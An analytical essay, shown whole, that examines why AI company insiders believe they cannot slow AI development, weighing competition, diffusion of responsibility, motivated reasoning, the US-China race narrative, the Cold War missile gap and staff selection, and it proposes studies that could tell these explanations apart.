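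One person can report a seizure or expose a company's secret, but slowing down AI might require many people to act together. If the seizure victim needed help from three of the five bystanders, the chance of getting it would be 18%, compared with 97% if each were as likely to act as a lone bystander. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore do more damage to a joint pledge than to whistleblowing.

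How much of this applies to companies is uncertain. Emergencies tend to happen quickly and without warning, as EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* notes, whereas AI developers have had years to discuss the danger. The students were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, and they hadn't caused the seizure. Companies also give particular people responsibility for safety. This may help, or it may lead everyone else to assume that the safety team is handling the problem. Darley and Latané tried something similar by having one recorded voice say that he worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All the students who heard him still reported the seizure, but there were only five.

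### A belief that protects a salary

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. A person with an interesting, well-paid job that may be dangerous to others would welcome the conclusion that "someone else would build it anyway", because it removes a reason to quit.

Sharing a decision can make it easier to be selfish. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had students choose whether to take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About a quarter of those deciding alone took the $6. In another version, two students decided together, and the stranger got $1 only if both chose selfishly. About two thirds of these students chose selfishly, although either one could have guaranteed the stranger $5. Some may have expected their partner to choose fairly, and each version had only about 20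 people deciding, but the result fits the idea that people use a partner as an excuse.

Many AI insiders say that AI could kill everyone, which is uncomfortable to believe about one's own work. If they simply believed whatever suited them, we would expect them to say that AI is safe. Not everyone who is fatalistic has an AI company salary to protect, either. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who gave a slowdown no chance, works at a university.

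For someone who accepts that AI is dangerous, the most convenient belief is that nobody can stop it but a careful person can make it safer. This belief excuses staying in the job and makes the work seem important. Insiders tend to say almost exactly this. They accept that one company can't stop AI, but rarely claim that it can't affect the risk. Motivated reasoning therefore explains what they say better than it would explain complete fatalism. But it is hard to test, because insiders may also say this because they have understood their situation correctly.

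### "China will do it"

Companies use the belief to argue against regulation. If China will build the technology regardless, any rule that slows American companies seems only to help China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

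OpenAI used the same argument in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, mentioning China more than 30 times. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the company has cited the race to oppose rules on using copyrighted material, which have little to do with catastrophe. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The AI Now Institute says that industry interests also use the race to argue against antitrust rules.

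Companies can draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants the United States to win by keeping advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's business or worldview seems to predict its policy better than the race does.

In the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more strongly that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A Transformer article by one of his co-authors gives some evidence for this. China's main plan for using AI across its economy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious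 state effort to build such a system would probably require.

An early example of the story came from OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

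Chinese competition is real, though. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence, and a Lowy Institute article describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models. They could overtake a company that stops development even without a national plan. Transformer also acknowledges that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say.

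Even if the story about China is mostly false, American companies still compete with one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same criticism of the US-China story but says that a race to artificial general intelligence does exist, mainly between companies based in the United States. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that a joint slowdown would fail because of China. It does much less to weaken the claim that one company can't stop AI alone, which would be true even if all its rivals were American.

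Describing AI development as a race could also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it keeps hearing that the United States is racing against it.

### The missile gap

American experts have misjudged a race before. In the late 1950s, many believed the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap".

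By September 1961, the agencies had much better evidence, largely from satellite photographs. Their top-secret *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the US State Department later published, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. The United States had been ahead all along, and later accounts put the true number of Soviet launchers at four.

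Some people had reasons to believe in the missile gap. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, dissented from the 1961 estimate and still put the number of Soviet missiles at about 50. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the earlier estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and many experts were sincere. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND at the time, later recalled that key experts thought they were in "a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The Bulletin's article calls efforts to beat an imagined lead "mistaken sprints".

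AI insiders could make a similar mistake about how close their rivals are. Suppose a leading lab thinks the next lab is three months behind, when it is really a year behind. The leader will underestimate its own influence, because it will think that stopping would delay the most advanced AI by three months at most, when the delay could be a year.

The missile gap was imaginary, but correcting that mistake about who was ahead didn't end the arms race. In 1961, the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, and US agencies expected it to have 75 to 125 intercontinental launchers by mid-1963. A similar mistake about AI may be harder to correct, because satellites can photograph data centres but not a lab's unreleased models.

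### Who stays

A company's staff can become more fatalistic without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, half of whom think that refusing to do the work would make a difference. If 20% of that group and 10% of the others leave each year, and the lab hires nobody, after three years it will have 256 people who think refusal matters and about 365 who don't, so the share who don't will have risen from 50% to 59%. Hiring could increase it further, because people who object to the work may never apply.

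The evidence that this has happened is thin. Coxon left Anthropic to avoid contributing to the race, but one resignation is weak evidence about an industry. Transformer mentions that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's progress left to found Anthropic. Their departure may have made OpenAI's remaining staff more fatalistic on average, but it didn't change the average for insiders as a whole, because they went on building frontier AI.

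Selection can also work the other way. Someone who thinks a safety job achieves nothing has more reason to quit than someone who thinks it could prevent a disaster. If people act on these reasons, safety teams would become less fatalistic over time, though other teams might not.

Selection is also easy to confuse with motivated reasoning. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, and his colleagues found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals less dangerous than those at universities did. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether their employers' interests influenced them or whether people who already thought chemicals were safe were happier to work in industry.

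### Control and dread

Slovic's work suggests that feeling powerless could raise insiders' estimates of the danger. In surveys in the late 1970s, he and his colleagues asked experts, students and members of two civic groups to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, including whether people could control the risk. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the most dangerous of the 30, and the experts ranked it twentieth.

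In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that people tended to dread hazards they considered uncontrollable and to think those hazards could be catastrophic. He combined these qualities into a measure called "dread risk". The higher a hazard scored on it, the more dangerous laypeople thought it was and the more they wanted the government to reduce it.

Insiders may think the danger is great partly because they feel powerless. The influence may also run the other way, as people usually assume. Feeling powerless can rationally raise an insider's estimate of the danger. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 30% chance that AI development will start to go badly wrong, and that people would correct it in time in two cases out of three. The chance of catastrophe is then 10%. If the insider decides that nobody could correct it, the estimate rises to 30%, with no new information about the technology.

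Feeling less control over a hazard may also make people fear it more, but Slovic's surveys don't establish this. They show only that the hazards people find uncontrollable are generally the ones they fear most. Psychologists also disagree about whether the dread measure captures an emotion or mainly reflects how severe the consequences would be.

The experts in Slovic's surveys were less affected by these qualities, and their ratings stayed close to expected annual deaths. AI insiders are also experts, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so they have to rely more on judgment, and feelings about control can influence their answers more.

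An insider's high estimate of the risk may have led to their low estimate of their own influence, or the other way around, so the two are not independent pieces of evidence that the situation is hopeless. The same applies to confident people. A chief executive who overestimates their own control may underestimate the danger as a result.

### Convenient and true

An engineer with valuable shares may believe that a rival would build the same system because the thought is comforting, but the belief may still be true. Checking it requires evidence about what the rival is doing, whatever the engineer's motives.

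Motives affect how much we learn from the engineer's opinion. Suppose we initially put the chance that a rival would quickly build the system at 50%. If engineers would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, hearing one say it should raise our estimate to 75%. If self-interest would lead them to say it 80% of the time even when it is false, our estimate should rise only to about 53%, because the opinion would then be weak evidence for the claim, though not evidence against it.

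### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Who should be most fatalistic | What should change the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Staff at companies with close rivals | Promises from rivals that outsiders can check |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Staff who share a decision with many others | Making one named person responsible |
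| Motivated reasoning | Staff with the most money or status at stake | Selling their shares or changing careers |
| Selection | Staff who have stayed longest | Nothing, since only the mix of people changes |

Researchers could compare insiders at leading and trailing companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the leading firm can reduce the current danger by slowing down. If insiders in such a race judged their influence accurately, those at the leading firm should feel more able to change the risk than those at the trailing firm. If both groups felt equally powerless, their belief would probably have another source. Recruitment complicates the comparison because Anthropic attracts people who want to make AI safer and may already think they can.

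A better study would survey the same people from the time they were hired until after they left, since a survey of current staff misses former employees. If the employees who stayed became more fatalistic as their shares grew in value, and less so after selling them, that would support motivated reasoning. If nobody's views changed but the less fatalistic people kept leaving, that would support selection.

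If competition causes fatalism, fatalism should also fall after rivals make commitments. The endorsements of September 2026 came amid alarming news about AI agents, so comparing fatalism before and after them would mix the effects of the two. Researchers could instead show a randomly chosen half of a company's staff the details of a rival's audited promise, then ask everyone how much their own company could change the risk. If researchers also asked how likely a catastrophe was, they could see whether people who came to feel more in control also became less afraid.

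Someone who says that OpenAI would go ahead, then points to China when OpenAI pauses, may have several real rivals in mind or may be looking for a new excuse. Asking people to write down in advance what would change their minds would make it easier to tell which.

Amodei's change of mind shows why such predictions have to be made in advance. In January 2026, he called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he asked for one. OpenAI had paused some training by then, but it hadn't promised to match a slowdown by Anthropic. His stated reasons were that AI was advancing faster and had become more dangerous, which suggests that what insiders think is possible depends on more than their rivals' behaviour. Critics can explain both positions by self-interest, since Anthropic had a business to build in January and shares to sell by September. Zhang Xiaorong, the Beijing analyst, told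 Global Times that the call for a slowdown could make any weakening in the company's revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". He may be right, but if self-interest can explain anything Amodei says, we can't use it to predict what he will say next.
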